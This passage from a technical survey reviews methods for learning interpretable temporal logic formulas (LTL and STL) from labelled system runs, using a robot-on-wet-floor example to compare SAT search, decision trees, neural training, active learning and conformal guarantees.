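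At size four, F(f∧w) and X(f∧w) are true of both bad runs and false of both good ones, which is the reverse of what is needed. Negating either would fix this but add a fifth subformula, and no other formula of size four works. At size five, the solver has 150 yes-or-no choices, 70 about the formula and 80 about where its parts are true, and it finds a solution. One solution is A. This table shows the truth values of its nodes on the bad run [f][f,w][ ][ ].

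| Node | Holds | Applies to | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | f | – | true | true | false | false |
| 2 | w | – | false | true | false | false |
| 3 | ∧ | 1 and 2 | false | true | false | false |
| 4 | ¬ | 3 | true | false | true | true |
| 5 | G | 4 | false | false | true | true |

Node 5 is false at step 0, as it should be for a run labelled "bad". On the good run [f][f][ ][ ], node 3 is false at every step, so nodes 4 and 5 are true at every step. The solver could just as well have returned the equivalent formula G(f → ¬w), or X¬(f∧w), which has a different meaning. If the engineer had asked for a formula true of the bad runs, the search would have ended at size four.

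Neider and Gavran did ask for a formula true of the bad runs in their main example. Three computers elect a leader by exchanging messages, and in one schedule of messages they commit to different leaders. The sample contained 20 orderings of the events in that schedule and 20 orderings of a schedule in which everyone agreed. The algorithm returned

¬recv(2,1) U comm(1)

which means that node 1 receives nothing from node 2 until node 1 has committed to a leader. The authors think that this hints at a specific reason for the inconsistency, and it does look like something an engineer would want to know. But they had deliberately left out of the log which leader each node committed to, because otherwise the algorithm might have ended up "stating the obvious", namely that the nodes had committed to different leaders. They also say that the experiment took a lot of manual effort. The formula is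 informative partly because people who already understood the protocol chose its vocabulary.

In tests on 192 artificial samples, the method often ran out of time once a sample had more than about 2,000 runs. So Neider and Gavran added a second algorithm, which applies the solver to small subsets of the runs and combines the resulting formulas in a decision tree. This algorithm finished on every sample, but its formulas were on average 1.41 times as large.

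### Splitting the runs with simple tests

A decision tree sorts runs through a series of tests. In 2016, Giuseppe Bombara and colleagues applied this idea to STL, using simple formulas as the tests, for example whether the speed exceeds a threshold at some moment in an interval. The algorithm chooses the test that makes the two resulting groups as uniform in their labels as possible, then splits each group again. Neider and Gavran point out that a user has to supply the basic forms of the tests beforehand.

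Liang, Cardona and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Optimal Signal Temporal Logic Decision Trees for Classification*, explain how to read a formula off a decision tree. Each path from the top to an endpoint marked "good" gives a formula that joins the tests along the path with "and", negating any test that a run must fail to follow that path. The full formula joins these path formulas with "or".

On the robot runs, a tree could first test whether the floor is wet at some point (F w). If it never is, the run is good. If it is, the tree tests whether the robot drives fast at some point (F f), and the run is bad if it does. The formula for good runs is ¬F w ∨ (F w ∧ ¬F f), which simplifies to ¬(F w ∧ F f).

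This rule separates the four runs, but it differs from A. It classifies a robot as bad if it drives fast on dry floor and slows down before a wet patch, which is what a careful robot should do. The tree makes this mistake because each test uses only one signal, so it has no simple way to express that two conditions never occur together. An engineer could add a test for the combination, but would first have to suspect that it matters.

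A standard tree algorithm picks its tests one by one and never revisits an earlier choice. Liang and colleagues instead use a solver to choose all the tests together, looking for the best tree overall up to a fixed depth. Their method lets the user penalise trees with many tests, but they set the penalty to zero in all three case studies to get the highest accuracy. In one of these, the tree sorted 200 signals from a simulated nuclear-industry process into four classes without error. The formula for one class has three alternatives joined by "or", each with three tests, and one of the tests is an "always" that covers a single time step. I doubt many people would call this formula a readable explanation.

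### Listing formulas from short to long

Mohammadinejad, Deshmukh and colleagues (2019) object in *Interpretable Classification of Time-Series Data Using Efficient Enumerative Techniques* that tree methods produce long formulas. Their algorithm goes through formula shapes in order of length, leaving blanks for the numbers. It starts with shapes such as x > c, moves on to G[0,τ](x > c), and then combines shorter shapes into longer ones.

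The algorithm fills in the blanks by binary search, which works because changing a number often affects a formula in only one direction. For example, raising c in G(speed < c) can only make the formula easier to satisfy. The search finds values at which every run of one class satisfies the formula, but at least one only just does. The algorithm then counts the runs of the other class that also satisfy it. If these make up less than 10 per cent of all the runs, the algorithm stops. Otherwise it tries other values and then the next shape. To save time, it skips any shape whose robustness matches that of an earlier one on a random sample of runs and numbers.

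The paper cites Occam's razor, and its algorithm applies the principle by stopping once it finds a formula with an acceptable error rate. For 38 recordings of a robot arm that either worked normally or hit something, the algorithm accepted a one-line formula about a torque signal with an error rate of 7.8 per cent and did not search for a slightly longer formula with fewer errors.

Some of the learned formulas are very short. To distinguish people who were moving from people who were sitting, standing or lying down, the algorithm learned G[0,49](stdx > −0.6544) from a smartphone signal, where stdx is the standard deviation of the acceleration in one direction. The formula made no mistakes on ten test runs. A standard deviation can't be negative, so the values must have been adjusted, and a reader who doesn't know how can't tell how much movement −0.6544 represents.

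That search took 22 seconds. Finding a formula with just one "and" and one "eventually" for 28 artificial signals took over an hour.

### Training a formula by gradient descent

In *TLINet*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2024) learn the formula's shape and numbers together, using a neural network whose parts correspond to the parts of an STL formula. Some layers compute margins over thresholds, some apply "eventually" or "always" over a time interval, and some join subformulas with "and" or "or". The output is the robustness of the whole formula, so a positive output classifies the run as good. Training uses gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the network's numbers to reduce the error.

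Gradient descent works on quantities that can change gradually, but the choice between "always" and "eventually" in a formula is discrete. TLINet therefore learns a probability for each such choice and for including each subformula. After training, taking the more probable options gives an ordinary STL formula.

The maximum and minimum in the definition of robustness also make training harder, because at any moment each depends on a single value in the signal, which gives the network little to learn from. A common remedy is to replace the maximum with an average that gives larger values more weight, but this can change the verdict. Li and colleagues showed this in 2022 with the five-value signal that satisfies F[1,4](s > 1) with robustness 0.1. The usual average gives −0.202, so the network would treat the signal as a violation. Their modified average gives 0.073, and they prove that its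 sign is always right if two settings are large enough. Without such a guarantee, the formula that people read could classify a signal differently from the network.

The 2022 network could not place one temporal operator inside another. This restricted grammar was chosen partly because it was considered easy to interpret. Like the robot tree, the network applied "always" to one threshold at a time, so it could not express A compactly. TLINet allows nesting and instead penalises each subformula the network includes. In both versions, a person sets the maximum formula size by choosing the network size.

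### An experiment with ship tracks

TLINet's main test uses a naval surveillance scenario with 2,000 ship tracks, half normal and half anomalous. Each track gives a ship's x and y position over 60 time steps. Normal ships arrive from the open sea, pass between a peninsula and an island, and head for the port. Anomalous ships veer towards the island, or follow the normal route at first and then return to the open sea.

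Li and colleagues trained three versions of TLINet, each with a more complex structure than the last, and compared them with earlier methods and with an LSTM, a standard neural network for sequences.

| Method | Misclassification rate | Time | Formula for normal ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| TLINet, simplest | 0% | 27 s | F[55,60](x < 25.89) ∧ G[0,16](y > 23.77) |
| TLINet, middle | 0% | 103 s | F[58,60](x < 31.00) ∧ G[10,16](y > 24.60) |
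| TLINet, most complex | 0% | 129 s | F[49,55](x < 37.05) ∧ G[11,14](y > 23.71) |
| Boosted decision trees | 1% | 1,996 s | F[28,53](x ≤ 30.85) ∧ G[2,26](y > 21.31 ∧ x > 11.10) |
| Single decision tree | 1.95% | 140 s | three alternatives with seven tests in all |
| LSTM | 0% | 19 s | none |

The LSTM was just as accurate and faster to train, so the argument for using TLINet here depends on what people can learn from its formulas. The paper interprets the first part of each formula as "the vessel eventually reaches the port" and the second as "the vessel always does not reach the island".

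The second reading goes well beyond the formulas. In the last TLINet formula, "always" covers only steps 11 to 14. A ship could stay clear of the island during those four steps, run onto it at step 25, continue to the port and still count as normal. The short interval is enough to classify these tracks, presumably because the ships that veer towards the island have already left the normal route by then. The formulas also use different thresholds for reaching the port, ranging from 25.89 to 37.05. They don't name the port or the island, so a reader has to identify both from a map. The paper's English sentences are a sensible guess about how normal ships behave, but they draw on knowledge of the scenario as well as on the formula. The paper also mentions no separate test tracks for this experiment.

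Liang and colleagues make the opposite mistake in interpreting a formula for the same scenario. Part of it is ¬F[50,59](x ≥ 25.483), which means x stays below 25.483 throughout the interval. They take it to mean that normal ships "eventually enter the harbor" during that time, which is a weaker condition. If specialists can misread their own two-part formulas, it is hard to assume that short formulas are self-explanatory.

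### Scoring formulas by contrast

*Bayesian Inference of Linear Temporal Logic Specifications for Contrastive Explanations* (Kim, Muise and colleagues, 2019) copes with mislabelled runs by giving each formula a probability instead of requiring a perfect fit. The paper defines a contrastive explanation as a constraint that one set of plans satisfies and the other does not, and its program returns several such constraints.

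The program builds formulas from seven templates that are common in software engineering. Four of them concern one proposition: it always holds, it holds at some point, it holds during at most one unbroken stretch, or it eventually holds for good. The other three relate two propositions: one holds until the other does, one is always followed by the other, or one occurs only if the other has occurred before. A formula can join any number of instances of one template with "and", but it can't mix templates.

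A formula's score is its prior multiplied by its likelihood. The prior is the formula's probability before anyone looks at the runs. It falls with every added "and", and a designer can raise it for favoured templates or propositions. The likelihood measures how well the formula separates the two sets of runs. In the experiments, each run on the correct side contributes a factor of 0.99 and each run on the wrong side a factor of 0.01, so classifying one more run correctly multiplies the likelihood by 99. This far outweighs the penalty for one more "and". The preference for short formulas therefore matters mainly when formulas fit about equally well.

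There are too many formulas to score them all, so the program takes a random walk. At each step it usually adds or removes one part of the current formula, but about one time in five it draws a new formula from the prior. It accepts or rejects the new formula according to the scores, so it visits high-scoring formulas most often. After 2,000 steps, it reports the formulas it visited most.

On problems from planning competitions, this took less than five seconds, while Neider and Gavran's solver often exceeded a five-minute limit. But the comparison favours the templates, because the hidden rules were generated from the same seven templates. The templates would do badly on the robot runs. If the log records only f and w, no template can separate good runs from bad ones, because none can forbid two propositions from holding at the same step.

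A similar limit appeared in a simulated air-combat exercise. An expert had divided 24 recorded missions into 16 positive and 8 negative ones. Within a second, the program found ten formulas that each misclassified only one mission, an accuracy of 0.96. One required friendly losses to stay below 25 per cent and the strike aircraft never to come under fire. Another required losses to stay below 25 per cent until the weapon release. The expert found the formulas consistent with the mission's aim of air superiority. But discussion with the expert also revealed that the correct rule combined different templates, so the program could not have found it however many missions it was given.

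### From one formula to a stock of concepts

Work in 2025 moved away from using a single formula as the classifier. In *Towards Interpretable Concept Learning over Time Series via Temporal Logic Semantics*, Ferfoglia, Silvetti and colleagues (2025) argue that most earlier STL methods describe a whole class without explaining why a particular run belongs to it. Their network starts from a fixed set of STL formulas, which they call concepts, and learns a weight for each.

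To build the stock, they draw random formulas from a grammar that limits the number of variables and the complexity. They keep a formula only if its robustness values on a set of sample signals differ enough from those of the formulas already chosen, and they prefer the simpler of two similar ones. For a new run, the network computes the robustness of every concept and compares it with the values typical of other classes:

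score = (robustness in this run − average in the other class) ÷ standard deviation in the other class

Suppose the concept is "the speed stays below 1.2". If its robustness is 0.3 in this run, and in bad runs it averages −0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, the score is 4, so the run's speed is very unlike that of a bad run. The network combines such scores to predict the class, and the concepts that contributed most, joined with "and", become the explanation for this run. To describe a whole class, the method collects the explanations of its training runs and looks for a subset with low total complexity that covers all the runs.

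*Guided by Stars* (2025), a later paper on the same approach, contrasts it with methods that try to rationalise a black-box prediction after training. The contrast is partly fair, because the concepts do feed into the prediction. But Ferfoglia and colleagues also simplify the chosen formulas afterwards, adjusting their thresholds and removing parts that are always true or always false in the data. The formula a person reads is therefore an edited version of the one the network used, and someone has to check that the two still agree. The paper mentions competitive early results but leaves the main experiments, on over 140 classification tasks, for later.

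*Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications For Stochastic Systems* (Roy, Pote and Parker, 2025) starts from good and bad Markov chains, which give the probability of each next state, whereas earlier methods start from individual runs. The learned formulas can express probabilities, for example that a robot reaches its charger at least 90 per cent of the time. The method still enumerates formulas from a grammar and aims for concise ones.

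### Formula size as a stand-in for readability

Most of these methods treat small formulas as readable, but they measure size differently. A has size five on Neider and Gavran's measure. Camacho and McIlraith first push every "not" inwards until it applies to a single proposition, which turns A into G(¬f ∨ ¬w). They then count a negated proposition such as ¬f as one item, so A has size four. This makes A the same size as F(f∧w), the formula that describes the bad runs, whereas A is the larger of the two on Neider and Gavran's measure. Kim and colleagues instead count the parts joined by "and".

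In STL, the usual complexity measures also ignore the numbers in a formula. TLINet defines complexity as the number of subformulas, so G[11,14](y > 23.71) is no more complex than an "always" that covers the whole track. Yet the paper's English reading of the formula leaves out the interval.

The papers offer little evidence that small formulas are easier to understand. Neider and Gavran write that they "believe" it, and they describe decision trees as easy to comprehend without testing this on readers. Mohammadinejad and colleagues say only that smaller formulas "may be more human-interpretable". The air-combat expert is the closest any of these experiments comes to having a reader. A size limit, a simple grammar and familiar templates are reasonable design assumptions, and they also make the search faster. But they reflect the designers' idea of readability, and a formula that satisfies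 them may not help anyone else.

Xu, Ornik and colleagues (2018), in *Information-Guided Temporal Logic Inference with Prior Knowledge*, instead look for formulas that are true of the data with high probability and also add to what the reader already knows. To measure this, they represent the reader's prior knowledge as a probability distribution over runs and calculate how much information the formula adds to it. A short formula that everyone already expected to be true would score poorly, which seems right for an explanation. However, someone has to supply the distribution, and the engineer who built a robot would need a different one from a visitor who has just met it.

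## Whether a learned formula says something real about the data

The formula A = G¬(f∧w), which means "the robot never drives fast on wet floor", may be the wrong rule even if a reader understands it. Other formulas fit the same four robot runs but give different results from A on runs that nobody has recorded. Treating A as a discovery about the robot therefore requires a reason to prefer it to the others.

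### Rivals that fit the same runs

| | Formula | Reading | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | G¬(f∧w) | The robot never drives fast on wet floor. | 5 |
| B | ¬(F f ∧ F w) | No run contains both fast driving and wet floor, even at different steps. | 6 |
| C | G(w → G¬f) | From the moment it is on wet floor, the robot never drives fast again. | 6 |
| D | ¬X(f∧w) | The robot is not driving fast on wet floor at step 1. | 5 |

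A decision tree could learn B from these runs. D is equivalent to X¬(f∧w) on any run of two or more steps. All four formulas are true of both good runs and false of both bad ones. They can all fit because the bad runs are so alike. In both, speed and wet floor coincide only at step 1. Three other runs distinguish the formulas.

| Run | What the robot does | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
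| [f][f][w][ ] | slows down before a wet patch | true | false | true | true |
| [w][ ][f][ ] | speeds up after leaving a wet patch | true | false | false | true |
| [f,w][ ][ ][ ] | starts out fast on wet floor | false | false | false | true |

Which formula is right depends on the robot. If its wheels stay slippery for a while after a puddle, speeding up during that time may well cause a skid, so C would be closer to the truth than A.

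In the order B, C, A, D, every run that satisfies one formula also satisfies the next, so labels for two well-chosen runs are enough to pick one of the four. If the observer calls [w][ ][f][ ] good, B and C are wrong, and a label for [f,w][ ][ ][ ] decides between A and D. If the observer calls it bad, A and D are wrong, and a label for [f][f][w][ ] decides between B and C. But the recorded sample contains none of these three runs.

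The same problem occurs with larger samples. The three TLINet formulas for normal ships all classified the 2,000 tracks without error. But if a ship stays clear of the island and comes to rest at x = 30, one formula classifies it as anomalous and the other two as normal.

### The argument from simplicity

A and D both have size five, so a preference for short formulas can't choose between them. It does count against B and C, and the argument for trusting it runs roughly as follows:

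- the labels follow a rule that LTL can express with the recorded propositions;
- that rule is short;
- there are few short formulas, so a short formula is unlikely to fit many runs by luck;
- the algorithm returned the shortest formula that fits;
- therefore, the returned formula is probably the rule.

The claim about luck has solid mathematics behind it. Suppose a formula misclassifies more than a share ε of the runs that the robot produces. The chance that it fits m independent runs is then less than (1 − ε)^m. If the algorithm chooses among H formulas, the chance that any such formula fits all the runs is at most

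H × (1 − ε)^m

*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) describes a learner that generates up to 5.1 million formulas over three propositions. With that many candidates and ε = 5 per cent, 360 runs bring the bound below 5 per cent. With four runs, the bound is above four million, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1.

However, the calculation works for any 5.1 million formulas listed before looking at the data, even if they are long and strange. A size limit helps because it keeps the list of candidates small, but this is not evidence that short rules tend to be true. The calculation also shows only that the formula will make few mistakes on runs of the same kind. If this robot only ever meets wet floor at step 1, A and D have the same error rate, and no number of recorded runs will distinguish them.

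The length of the true rule depends on which operators the language treats as basic. If the only temporal operators are X and U, A becomes ¬(true U (f∧w)), which has six subformulas, so D is shorter than A. If the language has a single operator for "never", A has four subformulas and D is longer. The formulas' meanings and the runs are the same in both cases, and no fact about the robot determines which operators are basic.

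The usual operators arguably match the way people think about rules. This seems right when a person labels the data by applying a rule, because people tend to apply rules that they can state briefly. It is less convincing when the labels record skids, because the physical conditions that cause a skid need not be simple to state in the terms engineers use.

Algorithms also can't always find the shortest formula. Ten Cate, Fisman and Ohayon report in *Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples (full version)* (2026) that other researchers have proved that finding a formula to fit a sample is NP-complete for almost all standard fragments of LTL. A program can check a proposed formula quickly, but no known method finds one quickly for every sample. The problem stays this hard as long as formulas may contain any number of binary operators, such as "and" or U. In practice, designers limit the search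 with templates or a maximum depth, so "the shortest formula" often means the shortest one the program considered.

The assumption that the recorded propositions are enough is easy to overlook. Suppose the robot skids only where a wet floor has also been polished, and every wet stretch in the recorded runs happened to be polished. A then fits perfectly, and the data contain no sign of the polish. A formula can't include an unrecorded factor, which may even be a common cause of the recorded events and the label. In their experiments with a simulated robot arm, Li and colleagues kept only horizontal positions and discarded all other data, including the images, so their formula could describe failures only in terms of where things were on the table.

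### What a finite set of examples can settle

Perhaps more examples would single out formula A. Ten Cate and colleagues study when this is possible. They say that a set of labelled runs characterises a formula if every formula in the language that fits the runs is equivalent to it.

No finite set of runs characterises A among all LTL formulas. The rule "the robot does not drive fast on wet floor during the first n steps" agrees with A on every recorded run if n is larger than the length of the longest one. Adding a longer run could refute this rule, but the same rule with a larger n would still agree with A on every run.

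For finite runs and at least two propositions, Ten Cate and colleagues work out exactly which sets of operators allow every formula to have a characterising set of examples. There are six largest such sets, and all are very limited. A language must leave out U and at least one of "and" and "or". Meeting both conditions isn't enough, because a language whose only operators are F and "and" still fails. In that language, no finite set of runs separates "at some point fast and wet together" from all the formulas that require fast, then wet, then fast, and so on for some number of alternations.

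These rivals get longer as the runs do, so a size limit eventually excludes them. There are only finitely many formulas below any fixed size, and each one that is not equivalent to A can be ruled out by a run on which it disagrees with A. A finite set of examples can therefore identify the true rule, up to equivalence, if that rule is within the size limit.

Ten Cate and colleagues also consider patterns that stand for infinitely many runs. Two patterns characterise A among all LTL formulas about f and w: every run with a step that is both fast and wet is bad, and every run without such a step is good. But an observer who can confirm both patterns has already stated the rule, so an algorithm has nothing left to learn.

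A weaker result covers all of LTL on finite runs. Suppose a learner goes through all formulas in a fixed order and returns the first one that fits the data. For each inequivalent formula that comes before the right one, a teacher who knows the rule can supply a labelled run that rules it out. The learner then returns the right formula, and further correct labels will never change its answer. But an engineer who has only recorded runs doesn't know the rule, and so can't tell whether the recordings include the necessary runs.

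### Asking about the runs on which rivals disagree

Roy and Huang turn this idea into a practical method for someone who can recognise good runs but can't write the formula. Their learner works as follows:

1. It collects labels for a few initial runs and lists every formula, up to a limit on size and nesting, that fits them.
2. It takes one of the smallest as its current hypothesis and picks a rival from the list.
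3. It searches for a run on which the two disagree. If there is none, the two are equivalent, and it drops the rival without asking anything.
4. Otherwise, it asks the teacher to label that run and deletes every formula that the label contradicts, which always includes either the hypothesis or the rival.
5. It repeats this until no remaining formula disagrees with the hypothesis on any run.

The shortest run the learner can ask about to tell A and D apart is the single step [f,w], which A classifies as bad and D as good. If the true rule is on the list, the learner will always end with a formula equivalent to it.

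Roy and Huang tested the method on 36 target rules, using a program as the teacher. For 20 of the rules, any sequence of events was allowed. The learner found an equivalent formula in all 100 attempts and needed 16.2 labels on average, ten of them for the random initial runs. This low number is less surprising given that labels that halved the list each time would reduce five million formulas to one in about 23 steps. The other 16 rules concerned simulated environments, such as an office and a taxi service, where only some sequences are possible. The learner succeeded in all 80 attempts on these rules, with 12.5 labels on average.

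The method was much less reliable when it compared the hypothesis with only three rivals before stopping. When it chose the three that behaved most like the hypothesis, it succeeded in 64 of 100 attempts with unrestricted runs and in 40 of 80 in the environments. It often stopped because all three were the hypothesis written in another way.

High accuracy is weak evidence that a formula is right. Roy and Huang took the 135 wrong formulas that the shortened method had produced in the environments and tested each on random runs. Sixty runs revealed errors in only 3 of them, and 300 revealed errors in 21. On 20,000 further runs, the formulas whose errors had not been found had an estimated error rate of at most 0.2 per cent. An engineer would probably accept a formula that classified 99.8 per cent of runs correctly, yet each of these disagreed with the true rule about at least one run that could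 occur in the environment.

Even the full method can't distinguish between formulas that agree on every possible run. In the taxi environment, "the passenger eventually reaches the destination" and "the taxi picks up the passenger and later the passenger reaches the destination" are equivalent, because no delivery can happen without a pickup. Both formulas classify runs identically, but a reader might conclude from the longer one that the person labelling the runs cared about the pickup.

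The method also has demanding assumptions. The simulated teacher never made a mistake, so the results don't show whether people can label such artificial runs reliably. The limit on formula size was always one above the size of the true rule. In some experiments, the teacher also gave a hint about the rule, and the learner searched the formulas that matched the hint first. With wrong hints, success fell from 100 to 74 or 58 of 100 attempts, depending on the kind of hint. Every formula the learner returned still fitted all the labels it had received, so checking a formula against those labels could not reveal that the hint was wrong.

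### Learning from good runs only

Sometimes there are no bad runs to learn from. Roy, Gaglione and colleagues point out in *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only* that collecting bad runs of a medical device or a self-driving car could mean injuring patients or hitting pedestrians. But with good runs alone, the shortest formula that fits is "true", which gives no information about the system because every run satisfies it.

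One remedy is to prefer tight formulas, meaning ones that accept as few runs as possible, while limiting their size. Without a size limit, the tightest formula accepts exactly the recorded runs, which is just as uninformative. Roy and colleagues look for a formula within the limit that accepts all the good runs and cannot be replaced by another such formula that accepts only some of the same runs. Several formulas can meet this condition, since two formulas may each accept runs that the other rejects.

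On the robot's two good runs, the preference for tight rules selects the wrong kind of rule. B accepts both runs and is stricter than A, so the method rejects A whenever the size limit is six or more. B forbids a robot that drives fast on dry floor from ever crossing a wet patch, however slowly. Neither good run includes both behaviours, and the method treats the combination as forbidden. The user has to choose the size limit, which determines how much the method forbids just because it is missing from the good runs.

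For numerical signals, the trivial solution is an extremely loose threshold. If the fastest good run reaches a speed of 1.1, "the speed always stays below 100" fits every good run. TeLEx, a method for learning the numbers in an STL formula from good runs, discourages this by rewarding a small positive robustness. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction for Signal Temporal Logic Inference with Many Classes*, use its reward function, where r is the robustness and β controls where the peak lies:

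reward = 1 ÷ (r + e^(−βr)) − e^(−r)

With β = 20, the reward peaks at a robustness of about 0.15. In the speed example, a limit of 100 gives a robustness of 98.9 and a reward of 0.01, while a limit of 1.25 gives a robustness of 0.15 and a reward of about 4.1. The reward therefore favours a limit just above the speed of the fastest good run. This makes the formula informative about the recorded runs, but a slightly faster good run would violate it.

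Wang and colleagues found that tightening formulas made them perform worse even on recorded behaviours. When they tested tightened formulas for three kinds of ship track on new tracks, the share of tracks that satisfied the formula for their own kind fell from 92.4 to 87.3 per cent.

### Wrong labels and tolerated errors

The methods described so far assume that every label is correct. *Learning Linear Temporal Properties from Noisy Data* (Gaglione, Neider and colleagues, 2021) adapts Neider and Gavran's method to samples with some wrong labels. It replaces the SAT solver with a MaxSAT solver, which handles both required and optional conditions. The required conditions ensure that the formula is well formed and its truth values are computed correctly. Agreement with each label is optional but adds to the formula's score. The solver looks for the formula of size n with the highest score, and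 the algorithm raises n until the misclassification rate is within a tolerance the user sets.

Gaglione and colleagues generated 148 samples from common LTL patterns, then made a noisy copy of each by flipping up to 5 per cent of its labels. Each attempt had a time limit of 15 minutes.

| Method | Timeouts, clean labels | Timeouts, noisy labels | Average size, clean | Average size, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
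| Exact fit (Neider and Gavran) | 36 | 124 | 3.76 | 5.96 |
| MaxSAT, up to 5% errors | 27 | 87 | 2.86 | 2.95 |
| MaxSAT, up to 10% errors | 26 | 40 | 2.59 | 2.54 |

A few wrong labels made the exact method fail on most samples. When it finished, its formulas were larger, as one would expect if they had to fit the wrong labels. The tolerant method's formulas stayed small.

But the tolerant formulas were also smaller on the clean samples, which had no errors to ignore. This is partly because the methods timed out on different samples, and partly because a tolerance lets the algorithm stop early and treat genuine exceptions as noise. On the four robot runs, a tolerance of 25 per cent makes it stop at size three with a rule such as G¬w, which misclassifies the correctly labelled run [ ][w][w][ ]. Setting the tolerance well requires knowing roughly how many labels are wrong, which can't be determined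 from the sample.

### What a conformal guarantee covers

Conformal prediction takes a different approach to uncertainty. It leaves the formula as it is and attaches a statistical guarantee to its predictions. Li and colleagues apply it to STL formulas in these steps:

1. Divide the labelled runs into a training set, a calibration set and a test set, and learn a formula from the training set.
2. Use part of the calibration set to find a margin m, the smallest distance from zero of the robustness of any correctly classified run.
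3. Score how badly a run fits a label. The score is 0 if the robustness is on the correct side of zero and at least m away from it, 1 if it is closer to zero than m, and a large number M if it is on the wrong side by more than m.
4. Compute this score for the n remaining calibration runs, using their true labels, and sort the scores. For an accepted failure rate α, the cutoff is the score at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.
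5. For a new run, predict every label whose score is no higher than the cutoff.

The prediction is a set that may contain "good", "bad", both or neither. The scores depend only on how the robustness compares with m, so the choice of units doesn't affect them.

Suppose there are 19 calibration runs, of which 17 score 0, one scores 1 and one scores M. For α = 10 per cent, the cutoff is the 18th-lowest score, which is 1. If a new run satisfies the formula by more than m, the prediction contains only "good". If its robustness is within m of zero, both labels score 1, so the prediction contains both.

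The set contains the true label with probability at least 1 − α. If the new run comes from the same source as the calibration runs, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking, so it is among the lowest 18 with a probability of at least 90 per cent. This holds for any data and any formula, provided the runs are exchangeable, meaning that the order in which they arrived carries no information.

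The guarantee does not ensure that the predictions are informative. With the same 19 runs and α = 5 per cent, the cutoff is the 19th score, M, so every prediction is "good or bad", which is always correct but useless. The average size of the prediction sets therefore matters too, and is ideally one.

Li and colleagues also used conformal prediction during training, by rewarding formulas for which the true label fits much better than the false one. They tested this on 2,000 simulated attempts at each of two robot-arm tasks: putting a block in a basket without violating a constraint, and putting in block A and then block B. Compared with ordinary TLINet training, the misclassification rate fell from 1.25 to 0.5 per cent on the one-block task and from 5.4 to 2.2 per cent on the two-block task. The average prediction set size stayed at one for failure rates as low as 0.5 per cent on the one-block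 task and 1 per cent on the two-block task.

### Shifted data and many classes

Training a robot in one building and using it in another violates the exchangeability assumption. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift*, deal with the case where the mix of runs changes but the rule for labelling them doesn't. They estimate how much more common each kind of run is in the new setting by comparing its distance to its nearest neighbours in the old and new data. They then give more weight to calibration runs that resemble those in the new setting when the algorithm sets the cutoff. They also use a limited set of runs from the new setting to adjust the formula.

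The guarantee carries over exactly only if the weights are exactly right, and in practice they are estimates. Very uneven weights also waste data. Wang and colleagues measure this with the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights)

If one of 100 calibration runs has weight 100 and the others have weight 1, the effective sample size is about 4. In the experiments, weighted and ordinary conformal prediction gave nearly the same results once the formula had been adjusted, so the weights contributed little.

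Weighting cannot make up for missing runs. If the robot never drove fast on a wet floor at step 3 in the old building, there is no such run to weight more heavily. The assumption that the labelling rule stays the same can also fail. If the log doesn't record who is in the corridor, an observer who objects to speed only near visitors will label runs with identical logs differently in a building without visitors.

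A guarantee for all runs together can hide poor results for a small group, such as the bad runs, just as a low misclassification rate can. In their paper on many classes, Wang and colleagues aimed for 90 per cent coverage but found large differences between classes. Coverage was only 79.4 per cent for one of three kinds of ship track and 46 per cent for one of seven classes of artificial signals.

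Their solution is to calibrate each class separately, using only that class's calibration runs. Coverage rose to about 92 per cent for all the ship classes and to 87.2 per cent for the problematic class of artificial signals. Across twelve robot-arm tasks, the lowest coverage rose from 75 to 87 per cent. Some results remain below 90 per cent because the guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets, and any particular small set may do worse. A drawback of separate calibration is that each class has fewer runs to calibrate with. On the robot-arm tasks, the average prediction set grew from 1.13 to 1.25 labels.

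### Correct labels from the wrong formula

Conformal prediction works with any formula, including a bad one. For example, G¬h, "the robot never calls for help", would give excellent conformal results even though the robot calls for help only after it skids. Wang and colleagues note that the guarantee concerns whether the prediction includes the true label, not whether the run satisfies the formula.

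Their robot-arm data has many classes, so the program has one formula per class and chooses the class whose formula the run comes closest to satisfying. It can therefore classify a run correctly even if the run violates its own class's formula. The formula for rotating a block required a height slightly outside the range of the recorded movements. No test run of that task satisfied the formula, so it was wrong as a description of how the arm rotated the block in those runs, yet the program classified 71 per cent of them correctly.

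Formulas learned from the artificial signals can be checked more directly, because the signals' designers generated each class from known requirements. The program classified 99.5 per cent of the test signals correctly, but its formulas contained only the conditions needed to tell the classes apart, so they can be true of the data without being the rules that produced it. For example, the formula for one class was "x stays above 3.5 from step 17 to step 19".

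The same thing happened in the two-block task, where the rule behind the labels is also known. The formula that Li and colleagues learned for successful attempts was

G[24,38](112.10 < x₁ < 146.98 ∧ 63.74 < y₁ < 88.83)

where x₁ and y₁ give the position of block A. It means that block A stays inside a certain box from step 24 to step 38. Block B doesn't appear, and neither does the required order. Li and colleagues regard this as a simplified but sufficient specification, and for classifying these attempts it nearly is. But an arm that puts block A in the basket on time and then drops block B on the table satisfies the formula and fails the task. Such attempts must have been rare in the data, or the formula would have made more mistakes. An engineer who wanted to know whether the formula captures the task would need to produce some of them deliberately, because more attempts of the usual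 kind would mostly confirm it.

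## Which events made one run pass or fail a formula

When a new run violates a chosen formula, an engineer may want to know which recorded events are responsible. "Responsible" can mean that certain events were enough to produce the verdict, or that changing them would have reversed it. Fionda and colleagues define both notions for LTLf and show how each determines the other.

### Locking and unlocking facts

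A run can be treated as a list of facts, one for each proposition at each step. The run [f][f,w][ ][ ] has two propositions and four steps, so it has eight facts. The fact f₁ means that the robot drives fast at step 1, and ¬w₀ means that the floor is not wet at step 0. Non-events count as facts because a run can break a rule when something doesn't happen.

Locking a fact keeps it as recorded. An unlocked fact may change, but the length of the run stays the same.

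- A sufficient reason is a set of facts that fixes the verdict when locked, whatever happens to the other facts. It must also be minimal, so that dropping any fact from it would leave the verdict open.
- A minimal change is a set of facts that makes the opposite verdict possible when unlocked, while all other facts stay locked. Again, no smaller part of the set may be enough.

A set of facts is minimal here if none of them is superfluous, even if another set has fewer facts. Every fact in a minimal change has to flip, since otherwise a subset would do.

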